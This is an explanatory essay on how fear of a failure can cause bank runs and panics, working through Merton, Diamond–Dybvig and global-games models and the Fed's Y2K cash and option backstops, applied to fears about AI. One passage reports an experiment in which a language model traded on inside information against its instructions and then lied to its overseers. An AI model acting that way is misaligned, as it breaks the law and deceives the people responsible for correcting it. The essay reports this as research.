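# Can Fear of an AI Failure Cause Runs and Panics?

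## How fear of a failure can bring the failure about

A run happens when many people withdraw from an institution at once because each fears being too late. In a bank run, the classic case, fear of a collapse can be enough to cause one, even if nothing was wrong with the bank beforehand. Banks, markets and online services now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that may malfunction or act against their users' wishes, and attackers may use AI to break into the software they depend on. A belief about AI can therefore give people a reason to empty an account, sell a share or switch off a server. Whether such a belief could cause a failure by itself depends on how beliefs cause failures.

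The sociologist Robert Merton named the phenomenon in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with an imagined bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing. One Wednesday, its president finds two dozen men queueing at the tellers' windows, although their payday is Saturday. They have heard that the bank is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than it owns. The rumour is false, but the queues lengthen through that day and the next, and the bank fails.

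Merton based the story on a maxim of an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." In Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation" that becomes true because people act on it. This doesn't happen in nature, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Merton also described a resulting "reign of error", in which the person who spread the rumour can cite the closed bank as proof that they were right. Similarly, a bank that closes after a scare about its AI systems may look, from the outside, much like a bank that those systems ruined.

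Merton's bank was a parable. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) points out that his main application was racial discrimination, which is also where his evidence came from. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers, which left many Black workers with little work except strikebreaking. Merton observed that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared where unions began to admit Black workers. This is decent evidence that self-fulfilling prophecies exist, but not much evidence of how often they cause banks to fail.

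Merton named the opposite case in a footnote: the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes people's behaviour. A warning about a software flaw is one example, if it leads engineers to repair the flaw. The same warning can work in both directions if engineers repair the flaw while customers rush to leave.

Merton thought that the circle breaks only when people abandon the original false belief, and he doubted that telling them the truth would make them do so. He did not explain whether a depositor who already knows that the bank is sound should join the queue after seeing it. Economists took another 35 years to give a precise answer.

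### Why a healthy bank can fail

A bank must give depositors their cash whenever they ask for it, but it has lent most of that money to people who will repay over years, and it cannot sell those loans quickly at a good price. It may therefore be solvent, meaning it owns more than it owes, and still lack liquidity, meaning enough cash to pay depositors today.

The economists Diamond and Dybvig (1983) argued in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* that the service a bank sells is letting depositors withdraw whenever they need to, even though it keeps much of their money in slow, profitable assets. People do not know when they will need their money, and they cannot buy ordinary insurance against needing it early because no insurer can check whether the need is real. A bank with many depositors does not need to check. It can estimate fairly well how many of them will need cash, even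 without knowing which ones, and invest the rest.

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a numerical example of the argument. A hundred people have 1 each to invest. The only available asset returns 1 per unit if cashed in early and 2 if held to the end. Twenty-five people will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which twenty-five. Anyone who invests alone ends up with 1 if they need the money early and 2 if they don't. A bank pools the money and offers each depositor a choice of 1.28 early or 1.813 at the end. It can afford this if 25 people withdraw early, because paying them 1.28 each requires cashing in only 32 units of the asset. The other 68 units grow to 136, which is enough to pay the remaining 75 people 1.813 each.

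The depositors accept a lower average return, 1.68 instead of 1.75, in exchange for more money if they have to withdraw early. This trade is worthwhile for people as averse to risk as Diamond assumes, who value receiving an amount x at 1 − 1/x. The bank's offer has an expected value of 0.391 to them, against 0.375 for investing alone. Diamond chose 1.28 as the early payment because it makes this expected value as high as possible.

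The trouble lies in the same 1.28. If everybody came early the bank would owe 128, and its entire portfolio would fetch only 100. Let f be the share of depositors who withdraw early. To pay them the bank cashes in a share 1.28f of its assets, the remainder doubles, and the depositors who waited divide it:

payment to each person who waits = 2(1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

| Share withdrawing early (f) | Each person who leaves gets | Each person who waits gets |
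|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| 40% | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| 56.25% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 65% | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| 79% or more | 1.28 until the money runs out | nothing |

The tipping point is 56.25%. If a larger share of depositors withdraws, everyone else does better by withdrawing too. Twenty-five of the hundred depositors withdraw in any case because they need the cash, so if 32 of the 75 patient depositors, fewer than half, also withdraw, the other 43 are better off withdrawing.

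Two outcomes are then stable, and each comes about if all the patient depositors expect it. If they expect one another to wait, they wait, because waiting pays 1.813. If they expect one another to leave, they leave, because waiting pays nothing. Unlike Merton's prophecy, which starts as an error, a Diamond–Dybvig run doesn't require anyone to be irrational or to believe anything false about the bank's loans. Even a depositor who knows that the bank is sound should join the queue if enough other people are going to.

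The run still leaves depositors worse off as a group. The bank can pay 1.28 to 78 people, and then it has almost nothing for the last 22. The average payment is 1, and each depositor could have got at least that much by investing alone, without any risk. Economists call this a coordination failure, an outcome that is bad for everyone and that nobody can escape by changing course alone. The run also harms borrowers, who have to stop what they were building when the bank calls in their loans. Diamond and Dybvig concluded that bank runs directly caused much of the economic damage of the Great Depression.

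Diamond and Dybvig argue that people who know a run is possible will still deposit at least some of their money if they think a run is unlikely enough, because the bank is the better deal whenever no run occurs. The bank could make itself safe from runs by paying only 1 to those who withdraw early, but then its customers could do as well without it.

In Diamond and Dybvig's account, almost anything that all the depositors see can start a run, including a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, a gloomy government forecast, or even sunspots. But it has to change what everybody expects by a large amount, all at once. In Diamond's example, patient depositors leave their money in the bank if they expect 27% of the others to withdraw, or even half. Such a large shift requires news that people know others have also received. Even a false newspaper story can start a run among readers who know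 it is false, if each of them thinks the rest will act on it. Diamond mentions that a large lobby helps a bank because it keeps the queue from reaching the street on a busy day.

A frightening report about AI could take the place of the newspaper story, but so could the sunspots. The model's weakness is that it allows any widely shared belief to close any bank, so it can't be used to tell a dangerous rumour from a harmless one.

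### How weak a bank must be before people run

Later economists fixed this problem by assuming that people are slightly unsure how strong the bank is. The simplest version of their model uses three numbers and a little algebra.

In a simple model, a bank of strength s survives if at most a share s of its depositors withdraw, so a bank of strength 0.3 can lose up to 30% of them. Strength is part of what economists call fundamentals, the real condition of an institution apart from what people believe about it. The model leaves out people who need cash in any event. A depositor who withdraws gets c. A depositor who waits gets 1 if the bank survives and d if it fails, where d < c < 1.

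Suppose first that everybody knows s exactly. A bank with a strength of 1 or more survives even if all its depositors leave, so nobody has a reason to leave. A bank with a strength below 0 fails even if all of them stay, so everybody leaves. If the strength is between 0 and 1, both outcomes are possible, as in Diamond's example. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) derives the same three zones for investors in a mutual fund. It also shows that if the fund can sell its holdings without a loss, the middle zone disappears and a self-fulfilling run is impossible.

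Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, attribute the two possible outcomes in the middle zone to two assumptions that theorists made for convenience. The first is that everyone knows the fundamentals and knows that everyone else knows them. The second is that each person is certain what the others will do. If each depositor instead has a private estimate of the bank's strength, with a small random error, there is a single run threshold. The bank suffers a run if its strength is below that threshold and does not if its strength is above it.

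The reasoning starts from the borderline depositor, whose impression of the bank leaves him exactly undecided. He knows that people with a worse impression than his will leave and that people with a better one will stay. How many are there of each? He has no idea whether his own error made him a little too gloomy or a little too cheerful compared with the rest, so his place in the ranking could be anywhere. The share of people withdrawing is, for him, equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The bank survives if that share is no larger than s, and the chance of this is simply s. Being undecided means that waiting and leaving are worth the same to him:

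s × 1 + (1 − s) × d = c

which gives a run threshold of (c − d) / (1 − d).

With c = 0.7 and d = 0, the threshold is 0.7. Compared with leaving, a depositor who waits gains 0.3 if the bank survives and loses 0.7 if it fails, so waiting makes sense only if the bank has at least a 70% chance of surviving. Every bank with a strength between 0 and 0.7 therefore fails, though it would have survived if its depositors had waited.

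Depositors settle on a cut-off of 0.7 because reasoning from the extreme cases rules out any other outcome. Depositors who think the bank's strength is below 0 leave whatever the others do. Someone whose impression is exactly 0 therefore expects about half of the others to have a worse impression and leave. A bank that weak could not survive this, so he leaves too. The same reasoning then applies to someone with an impression slightly above 0, and so on upwards, for as long as the chance of survival stays under 70%. A similar chain runs downwards from the depositors who think the bank could survive anything and therefore stay. The two chains meet at 0.7. Real depositors do not reason like this, and Morris and Shin do not claim that they do. They argue that people reach the same cut-off by following a crude rule of thumb, which is to treat every level of withdrawals as equally likely and act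 accordingly.

*Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, by Goldstein and Pauzner, extends the same analysis to the full Diamond–Dybvig bank. This is a harder problem because once a bank has run out of money, each additional person in the queue makes queueing less attractive. Goldstein and Pauzner still found a single threshold, assuming that the errors in people's impressions are evenly spread. Historians of banking tend to explain runs either by real bad news or by failures of coordination, and in this model both explanations are right. The bank's condition determines whether there is a run by determining what people expect of one another, and most of the banks that fail in the model would have survived if people had expected others not to run. How closely actual runs fit the model has to be checked against the historical record.

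Near the threshold, a small difference in a bank's strength decides whether everybody leaves. If impressions of the bank are off by at most 0.01 in either direction, a bank with a strength of 0.72 loses nobody and a bank with a strength of 0.69 loses everybody. Modest bad news therefore causes a run on a bank just above the threshold but has no effect on one far above it. A better deal for those who leave also makes runs more likely. Goldstein and Pauzner prove this for banks that promise a higher early payment, and in the simple formula a rise in c from 0.7 to 0.8, with d still at 0, raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. Morris and Shin find the same effect among lenders who hold collateral. More collateral reduces lenders' losses in a default but also makes a default more likely, because each lender is readier to pull out.

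This assumes that people rely mainly on their own impressions. A public signal, which everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees, can make both outcomes possible again if it is precise enough.

### What deposit insurance does

Raising d, the amount that a depositor who waited gets if the bank fails, to 0.5 while c stays at 0.7 lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4. A depositor who waits can still gain 0.3 but can now lose only 0.2, so a 40% chance of survival is enough to make waiting worthwhile. A bank of strength 0.5, which would have suffered a run before, now keeps its depositors without anyone putting money into it or the insurer paying out. If d rises to 0.7, the threshold drops to 0, and the only banks that fail are those that would have failed even without a run.

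Deposit insurance is a backstop, a standing promise of money or supplies that removes the reason to rush. In Diamond's example, the promise is 1.28 to everyone who withdraws early and 1.813 to everyone who waits, however many people withdraw early. Once depositors believe it, the patient ones have no reason to withdraw early, so only 25 people do, and the bank can pay everyone from its own assets. Diamond and Dybvig stress that a credible promise therefore costs nothing to keep, and they think governments are better placed than companies to make it credible. A private insurer has to hold reserves in case everybody claims, and might itself fail in a run. A government can raise the money afterwards by taxing people, including those who withdrew early.

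The main alternative is for the bank to suspend withdrawals. If it stops paying after the 25th withdrawal, it has 68 units left, which will be worth 1.813 to each person who waits, whatever those people fear. Patient depositors who know this in advance have no reason to run, so the bank never has to turn them away. Suspension works less well when nobody knows how many people will need cash. If 35 need it and the bank stops at 25, ten people with urgent bills go without. American banks suspended payments during the panics before deposit insurance existed, and Diamond and Dybvig quote the monetary historians Friedman and Schwartz as saying that those who lived through it found it anything but satisfactory.

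A central bank that lends to troubled banks can prevent runs much as deposit insurance does. But it decides case by case, and Diamond and Dybvig note that doubts about its willingness to lend can themselves start a run. An insurance law leaves less doubt. However, Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* points out that depositors who have stopped worrying also stop punishing a bank that gambles. So insurance lowers the threshold but also gives banks a reason to take risks that weaken them. Diamond and Dybvig expected that insurance would have to be accompanied by regulation.

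The formula also shows that protection helps by lowering the threshold when the money reaches people who stay in a failing institution, whereas money that makes leaving more comfortable raises the threshold.

### Four routes from belief to failure

Bank withdrawals are the best-understood way that fear of a failure can cause it. Fears about AI could also work through forced selling, congestion and precautionary shutdowns, but the same math does not apply to all of them.

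Diamond and Dybvig point out that runs can happen at any firm with illiquid assets and short-term debts, not only at banks. A lender who expects the others not to renew their loans does best to refuse as well, even if the firm would be solvent with all the loans renewed. The conditions for a run are a promise to pay on demand, assets that lose value in a hurried sale, and a rule that serves whoever comes first.

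Forced selling spreads losses by lowering prices. The mutual fund that Anand and colleagues describe has to sell more than one share's worth of assets to pay out one share, because hurried sales fetch less. Suppose that the fund has 100 investors, each holding one unit, and must sell 1.5 units for every unit it pays out. If 40 investors leave, the fund sells 60 units, and the 60 investors who stayed have 40 units between them. Each has lost a third of their holding. Losses can also spread beyond the fund, because lower prices can force others who have borrowed against the same assets to sell, and these sellers may have no opinion about AI. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, attribute this pattern to financial firms putting profit first in normal times and survival first in a crisis, when they hoard cash and sell everything except the safest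 assets.

Congestion occurs when a service fails because too many people use it at once, even though nothing in it is broken. A cash machine might hold enough notes for a normal week. If everyone who would have come during the next fortnight comes today instead, it will be empty by the afternoon, even if the bank behind it is in perfect health. The rush follows the same logic as a run, because early users get served and late ones do not. But congestion does not destroy value as a hurried sale of loans does, and it clears when the crowd goes home or more notes arrive. The danger is that people mistake it for something worse. Diamond's advice about the large lobby rests on this danger, as passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run is in progress. A banking app that hangs on a busy evening could give the same impression to far more people.

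A single operator can cause an outage by switching off a working service for fear that it will be attacked or will fail. This needs no crowd or tipping point, and the decision is often correct. Suppose an operator would lose 1 unit from a day offline and 20 from a successful attack. It should switch off whenever the chance of a successful attack that day is above 5%. At 6%, switching off is the right decision, but in 94 cases out of 100 users will lose a service that no attack would have broken. Even if each operator decides correctly for itself, hundreds of shutdowns on the same morning can do great harm, because services depend on one another and each operator counts only its own losses. Nobody finds out afterwards whether a shutdown prevented an attack, because the service is offline either way.

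Banks have a history of shutdowns too, in the form of suspended payments. Diamond and Dybvig cite a claim by Friedman and Schwartz that the Federal Reserve, then fairly new, may have made the runs of the 1930s worse by keeping banks from suspending early. The whole banking system eventually closed for a week, which was more severe than any earlier suspension. On that account, a smaller shutdown at the right moment would have prevented the week-long closure.

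A panic here means a rush by many people to protect themselves that does more harm than the event they fear. Each of the four routes can lead to a panic but need not. If the bank really is insolvent, or the attack really is coming, the people who withdrew their money or switched off their systems were right to do so.

### Three beliefs about AI

"Fear of AI failure" runs together beliefs that act on different parts of this machinery.

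Someone may believe that an AI system will malfunction, for example that a bank's lending model is wrong or that a trading program will do something its owners never intended. Danielsson and Uthemann give a reason to take this seriously. Serious crises are rare and unlike one another, so AI systems have the least to learn from in the situations where their decisions matter most. They also describe an experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues told a language model to obey securities law and to maximise profits. Given inside information, the model traded on it illegally and then lied to its overseers. In terms of the threshold, this kind of belief is about s, the strength of the institution. If the belief is correct, leaving is prudent. People can also extend a belief about one firm to others, because many firms build their systems on similar data and models. Switching the system off is part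 of the remedy, and a bank that distrusts its lending model can do this while keeping its branches open.

The belief that somebody will use AI to attack the systems people rely on is harder to contain. Danielsson and Uthemann observe that the attacker needs to find only one weakness while the defender has to watch everything, and more capable AI increases the attacker's advantage. An operator can switch off the targeted system but not the attacker's AI, so this belief readily leads to precautionary shutdown. It may also make deposit insurance a weaker backstop, because the promise to pay a failed bank's customers is worth less to someone who expects the attack to scramble the bank's records or block payments for weeks. Suppose that depositors had counted on d = 0.5 and, after a report of an AI-assisted attack, count on only 0.2. With c at 0.7, the run threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.625. A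 bank of strength 0.5 that was safe before the report now faces a run, even though its strength has not changed.

People may also believe that others fear one of these things, which requires no view about AI. A depositor may think that the bank's systems are sound and the talk of hackers is nonsense, and still withdraw, because the outcomes in the table above depend on what others do, whatever their reasons. This is the belief that fits Diamond's false newspaper story. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a small, coordinated burst of misinformation could push expectations past the run threshold. A run could then occur even if the feared AI failure never happened or was impossible.

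A withdrawal looks the same in bank records whichever of these beliefs prompted it, but the remedies differ. Engineers can repair a faulty model or close a security hole, so a prediction of failure that prompts them to do so may prevent the failure. They can do much less about what depositors expect of one another, because a repair that nobody hears about doesn't change how many withdrawals people expect. A credible backstop helps because depositors no longer need to consider how many others will withdraw when deciding whether to do so themselves. Without one, Diamond writes, a bank in the middle of a run has to convince all its depositors that the run will stop, and also make sure that each of them knows the others are convinced.

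## Preparing for Y2K: cash, credit and public reassurance, 1998–2000

In the late 1990s, the belief that computers might fail gave bank customers around the world a reason to withdraw cash before the same night, 31 December 1999. The problem, known as Y2K (short for "year 2000"), arose because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. According to *Y2K Options and the Liquidity Premium in Treasury Bond Markets* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2006), a financial firm could miscalculate interest, lose track of share trades or lock customers out of their accounts as a result.

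Engineers could repair the Y2K fault only by searching every program that handled dates. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, went through about 90 million lines of its own code and had to fix roughly a tenth, according to one of its governors, Kelley (2000), in *Learning from Experience*. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the United States spent $100 billion on the problem. One Fed system still had the fault just after New Year 2000 and sent millions of dollars to the wrong banks before staff fixed it two hours later.

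### How many people planned to withdraw cash

The authorities saw a second risk, which did not depend on whether the repairs worked. In *Money Market and the Century Date Change* (Fisher, 1999), Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's dealings in financial markets, told an audience of traders that he was interested in how people would behave while they were unsure. He argued that defensive reactions were at least as likely to cause trouble as the computers were. In March 1999, Kelley had similarly warned in *Mr Kelly's observations on Y2K compliance and the banking system* (Kelley, 1999) that citizens might worry so much that they created the kind of problem the Fed was trying to prevent.

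That same month the polling firm Gallup telephoned 2,653 American adults for the bank regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the results in *Gallup survey on Y2K* (1999). Of those with bank accounts, 62% said they would definitely or probably withdraw some extra cash. About 18% wanted enough for a week or less, 20% enough for several weeks or a month, and 8% enough for longer; the rest had not thought about it. Fewer than a fifth thought they were likely to empty their accounts.

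They were more pessimistic about other people. Only 7% doubted that their own bank would solve the problem in time, yet 47% expected people to panic and withdraw all their money before the end of the year, a larger share than expected cash machines to fail. Most of those who expected a panic did not plan to join it, contrary to what a simple model of runs predicts. Deposit insurance may partly explain this. The figures are less reliable than they look, since about 69% of the people Gallup tried to survey did not take part.

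By the autumn, fewer Americans planned to withdraw extra cash. Gallup's *Attitudes and Prospective Behavior of Banking Consumers Concerning Y2K* (1999), which asked a slightly different question, found that 39% would definitely or probably keep extra cash on hand. In a separate Gallup series, the share who had withdrawn all their money, or planned to, fell from 15% in March to 6% in mid-December. But Brittain Associates, whose figures appeared in American Banker's *Y2K Poll*, found no decline between March and September in the share of households inclined to stockpile cash, which was about one in three in September, although fewer people were worried about banking problems.

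People applied the same reasoning to supermarket shopping. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999) that many Chicago residents who expected no computer problems still wanted to stock up in case their neighbours emptied the shelves.

### Banknotes in the vaults and loans for banks

The Fed's simplest measure was to print money. For the fiscal year that ended in September 1999, it ordered eleven billion notes with a face value of $267 billion, partly for ordinary use and partly for Y2K. In August the Federal Reserve (1999) expected to have well over $200 billion in its vaults by the end of the year, enough to replace all of the roughly $170 billion circulating in the United States. The increase for Y2K was smaller than these totals suggest. American Banker's *Fed Will Squirrel Away $50B of Cash for Year-2000 Jitters* describes a plan to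 raise the stock from $150 billion to $200 billion.

Notes held in vaults had to be delivered to cash machines, and Kelley thought the biggest challenge was getting them to the right place at the right time. Banks also pay for the notes out of the balances they keep at the Fed, so even a sound bank could run those balances down and need a loan if its customers all wanted cash in the same week.

On 20 July the Federal Reserve (1999) therefore set up the Century Date Change Special Liquidity Facility to lend to banks from 1 October 1999 to 7 April 2000. It charged 1.5 percentage points more than the federal funds target, the Fed's target for the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. The facility's rate was 6.75% at the start and 7% from mid-November. Banks had to provide the usual collateral, but they did not have to try other lenders first, and they could use the money for anything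 and keep it until the facility closed. Borrowing peaked at $1.2 billion on 30 December, according to *United States*, a case study by the Yale Program on Financial Stability.

This left out securities dealers, which hold large stocks of government bonds and pay for them with very short loans, many of them renewed every day. Dealers could not borrow from the new facility, and banks would not promise to borrow from it on their behalf. Over the spring and summer, many firms had announced that they would trade and lend as little as possible around New Year. Fisher called this a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy", because a market with so few lenders could stop functioning after a small shock, even one unrelated to computers.

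### How the options worked

The Fed responded by selling dealers options to borrow from it, as Drossos and Hilton (2000) describe in *The Federal Reserve's Contingency Financing Plan for the Century Date Change*. The loans were overnight repurchase agreements, in which the dealer sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back the next business day at a slightly higher price. Each option covered $50 million and one of the three weeks between 23 December and 12 January. The holder could use it on any business day of that week.

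Suppose a dealer buys an option in October for the week of 30 December and pays for it at once. On the morning of Thursday 30 December, it tries to borrow $50 million overnight from its usual lenders. If they ask 5.6%, it borrows from them and ignores the option. If they ask 12%, or refuse to lend, it notifies the New York Fed by 10 o'clock, hands over its securities and borrows at 7%, 1.5 points above the target of 5.5%. The loan costs about $9,700 for the night, compared with $16,700 at 12%. On Friday the dealer repays the loan and can use the option again.

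A dealer benefits from holding the option in November even if it never uses it. Without the option, the dealer can repay a loan that falls due in early January only by borrowing from someone else, so each lender has reason to pull back if it expects the others to. Once the dealer holds an option, its lenders no longer have to guess what the others will do, because the Fed will lend if nobody else does. A dealer with enough options and collateral to cover all its borrowing could repay every lender even if they all pulled back. In the threshold model, the option raises the dealer's strength before any lenders pull back.

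The option also makes the dealer more willing to keep buying bonds from customers who need to sell, because the dealer knows that borrowing will cost no more than 7%. Drossos and Hilton add that dealers without options might benefit too, if they saw the holders trading normally and did the same.

The Fed creates the money it lends, so it could not run out, and it set the interest rate high enough that nobody would borrow in normal conditions. Sundaresan and Wang found that between 1991 and October 1999, the overnight rate that dealers paid was never more than 1.45 percentage points above the target, a gap it reached on 30 December 1996. An option to borrow at 1.5 points above the target would not have been worth using even that day. Fisher compared the options to flood insurance and said he hoped they would all expire worthless.

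The New York Fed sold the options at seven auctions between 20 October and 1 December. Every winning bidder paid the same price, the lowest that the Fed accepted. The table gives the results for options covering the week that included New Year, and the cost of insuring $50 million of borrowing for those seven nights.

| Auction | Dealers bid for ($ billion) | The Fed sold ($ billion) | Price (hundredths of a percentage point) | Cost per $50 million |
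|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | 116 | 18 | 10 | $972 |
| 27 October | 147 | 25 | 15 | $1,458 |
| 3 November | 136 | 50 | 16 | $1,556 |
| 10 November | 86 | 50 | 8 | $778 |
| 17 November | 83 | 30 | 8 | $778 |
| 23 November | 51 | 25 | 4 | $389 |
| 1 December | 53 | 25 | 2 | $194 |

Demand was stronger than the Fed had expected, so it sold more options and added two auctions. Over the three weeks it sold options on $481 billion of loans for just over $6 million. Dealers used none of the options. If they had used many, the Fed would have added so much cash to the market that it might have lost control of the overnight rate for a while, but it thought that would be much better than a breakdown in lending.

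### Did the options calm the Treasury market?

Sundaresan and Wang looked for an effect in the market for Treasury notes, which are loans to the US government. Traders can sell the newest notes more easily than older ones, so buyers accept a slightly lower yield on them. This gap in yields, called the liquidity premium, tends to widen when people fear they won't be able to sell. It narrowed substantially in the second half of 1999, although one might have expected fear of Y2K to widen it.

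Each option's price can be used to estimate how large a swing in interest rates its buyers expected. In three of the auctions, the swings implied for New Year week were about 2.5 times as large as those implied for the week before. By the last auction, the ratio had fallen to 1.7. In the past, dealers' actual borrowing rates had been about twice as variable around the end of a quarter as at other times, so by December the buyers apparently expected a calmer year-end than usual.

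They then tried to explain the daily liquidity premium from January 1999 to January 2000. A standard model, using the dates of Treasury auctions, the supply of new notes and conditions in other credit markets, accounted for 37% of the variation. When they added the ratio from the option prices, the figure rose to 66%, and with a measure of how eagerly dealers had bid, it rose to 70%. The premium fell as the options became cheaper. The result also held for five-year and ten-year notes separately, and over longer periods. They concluded that the Fed had eased dealers' fears and helped bring the premium down.

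That conclusion is plausible, but the regression supports it less strongly than those percentages suggest. Sundaresan and Wang had prices from only seven auctions. They drew straight lines between those prices and assumed that nothing changed before the first auction or after the last. The variable they added to the model is therefore little more than a decline over the autumn, and anything else that declined over the same weeks, perhaps including public worry about Y2K, would have fitted too.

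Their evidence from commercial paper, short-term debt that companies issue without collateral, is more persuasive. The Fed's options did not cover that market, and the extra interest that non-financial companies paid over Treasury bills rose from 0.32 percentage points on 30 November to 1.16 on 27 December. Strain therefore grew in this market while it eased where the Fed had offered a backstop. The comparison is imperfect, because unsecured lenders have more to fear in any crisis.

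Fisher instead attributed some of the calm to early alarm. Many firms feared a bad year-end, so they sold risky assets and tidied their accounts in August, months earlier than usual. That raised borrowing costs in the summer but left those firms with room to lend in the winter, and the high rates attracted new lenders. Drossos and Hilton noted that the extra cost of borrowing over New Year fell when the Fed announced the details of the auctions and again after the early results. Dealers also told them that the options had eased their anxieties, but Drossos and Hilton thought it impossible to establish how much the options had contributed.

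### What the authorities told the public

In a March 1999 speech to journalists, Kelley said bank customers needed to hear that they could get cash, that their records were safe, that supervisors were inspecting every bank, and that the government insured deposits up to $100,000. He refused to guarantee that nothing would go wrong and asked reporters to challenge experts who passed off opinions as facts.

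The Fed was relaxed about how much cash people should hold. The Minneapolis Fed's *Y2K and Your Money* likened the New Year to a winter storm, when people commonly buy a few more groceries and take out a little extra cash beforehand. It left the amount to them, but told them to do some homework and not to act on rumour or fear. This was sensible advice for avoiding congestion, because customers who took a little extra in advance would not be queueing at a cash machine on New Year's Eve, and banks could easily supply the cash if each customer took only a little.

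The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, worked largely through the banks. Its Y2K manager, Frank Hartigan, told bank directors in Bank Director's *The Problem of the Century* that they had to get their systems ready and then make sure customers knew. Many banks were slow to tell their customers. In March only 24% of people recalled hearing anything about Y2K from their bank, but by the autumn 70% had heard whether theirs was ready. Concern fell over the same period, which Gallup took as a sign that the information was reassuring people. That may be right, but the repairs were also further along by then.

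The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, under John Koskinen, coordinated preparations outside banking. Koskinen told Congress in November that the basic infrastructure was ready but that "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). A month later he warned on television that a panic could itself cause shortages of food, petrol or medicines, but said he saw no sign of hoarding so far, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Real Y2K Bug Bite May Be Public Panic* (1999). He had watched with some concern that spring as the British government ran a loud public warning. He told Retro Report years later that it is hard to calm people down again once officials have scared them.

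The regulators also publicised what depositors were planning. In November the Fed announced in *Gallup poll reports public confidence in banking Y2K readiness* (Federal Reserve, 1999) that the share planning to withdraw extra cash had fallen from 62% to 39%, and that most of those people meant to take less than $500. Depositors could see from these figures how many others planned to withdraw, and worse figures could have encouraged withdrawals. But the regulators had also published the March survey, in which 47% expected a panic, and no run followed.

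### How much cash people took

The autumn survey allows a rough estimate of how much extra cash customers planned to keep. Of the 39% who planned to keep any, about half wanted less than $500 and about a quarter wanted $1,000 or more, for an average of around $750. Across some 70 million people, that comes to a little over $50 billion, about a quarter of what the Fed had in store.

The Fed shipped about $80 billion in cash to banks in the last quarter of 1999, compared with $23 billion a year earlier, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Federal Reserve Reports Just One Year 2000 Glitch* (2000). The $57 billion increase measures banks' orders rather than customers' withdrawals, even though it appears to match the estimate. As of 1 December, Fisher had seen heavy demand from banks but nothing unusual from consumers, though many people who planned to withdraw cash meant to wait until the second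 half of the month. City National, a Los Angeles bank, increased its cash by about half but had only a handful of sizeable withdrawals, according to the Los Angeles Times article *As Y2K Fears Subside, So Do Cash Demands*. In January 2000, banks began sending their surplus cash back. In a much later YouGov poll, 9% of Americans aged 30 and over remembered their family withdrawing cash.

Even the $150 billion the Fed had originally planned to hold would have covered those shipments. The extra notes were not needed, unless people stayed calm because they knew about them.

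### Was a run coming at all?

Kelley was sure that the preparations had averted a disaster. Foreigners who had done less to prepare told him that they had been just as safe without the expense. The unused banknotes and worthless options cannot show who was right, because a backstop may go unused whether it worked or was never needed.

Countries that prepared less may be a poor test of whether the repairs were needed. Kelley reported no serious problems anywhere in the world and gave several reasons. Many countries had bought their computers recently and had few old programs to fix. Others copied repairs that American companies had published for free; in Jamaica, a small group of technicians reportedly fixed almost every public system and large private one within months. Some countries had hardly any computers. The Senate committee added that many organisations had made their repairs in the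 last two months of 1999 or had set their clocks back, and that governments tended not to report faults.

All of this explains why computers kept working, but it explains little about the absence of bank runs, because a run would have come in December 1999, before anyone knew whether the computers would work. The risk of a run depended on how frightened depositors were, and people in a country that did little about Y2K probably heard fewer warnings about it. Such a country may have escaped a run because its depositors were not alarmed. Other countries besides the United States also prepared their financial systems. The Bank of Canada gave its banks options to borrow for free, and the Bank of England lengthened its loans to the market and accepted more kinds of collateral. A proper test of whether backstops prevented runs would need a country with widespread fear and no backstop, and Y2K did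 not produce an obvious one.

The American evidence supports a different conclusion for each group. Ordinary depositors seem unlikely to have run even without the special measures. In March 1999, when three-quarters of people had heard nothing from their bank, most already trusted it and wanted only modest sums. Without extra deliveries, though, some cash machines would probably have run out, which might have frightened people who had been calm.

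Professional lenders had already begun to retreat. On 29 September, when three-month loans between banks first ran up to the New Year, their interest rate jumped from 0.13 to 0.68 percentage points above the rate on one-month loans. Sundaresan and Wang found only small similar movements at the end of September in the three previous years. These lenders had no deposit insurance and could see one another pulling back. Fear of Y2K was most likely to cause a failure in this market, and the Fed's options had some effect there.

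### A known date and a repairable fault

Kelley called Y2K "made to order" for a national effort because everybody knew what the fault was and when it would strike. He expected later technological dangers to be vaguer and harder to explain. Knowing the date gave the Fed more than a year to print notes and gave Gallup time to ask people about their plans more than once. It also let the New York Fed sell options that covered exactly the three weeks that worried people. Sundaresan and Wang point out that, in economic theory, this kind of option is suited to a shortage that would hit everyone on a date known in advance. The Fed used a similar design in June 2009 for the end of a financial quarter, another date known in advance. It sold options on $12 billion, and again nobody used them, according to the Yale Program on Financial Stability's study of the Y2K options.

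The date also ended the fear, because by the first week of January everybody could see that the banks were working. Most fears about AI have no such date. A bank whose systems withstood an attack last night still can't rule out another tomorrow, so a backstop against that fear might have to stay open indefinitely.

Finally, the Y2K fault did not adapt to repairs. Each program that engineers fixed stayed fixed, so officials could truthfully issue more confident statements every month. An attacker who uses AI to look for weaknesses can find a new one after officials have promised that all is well, which makes them harder to believe. Reassurance succeeded in 1999 in large part because it was true, so the episode does not show how depositors would have reacted to false reassurance.

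## Bank runs started by rumour, and whether sound banks fail

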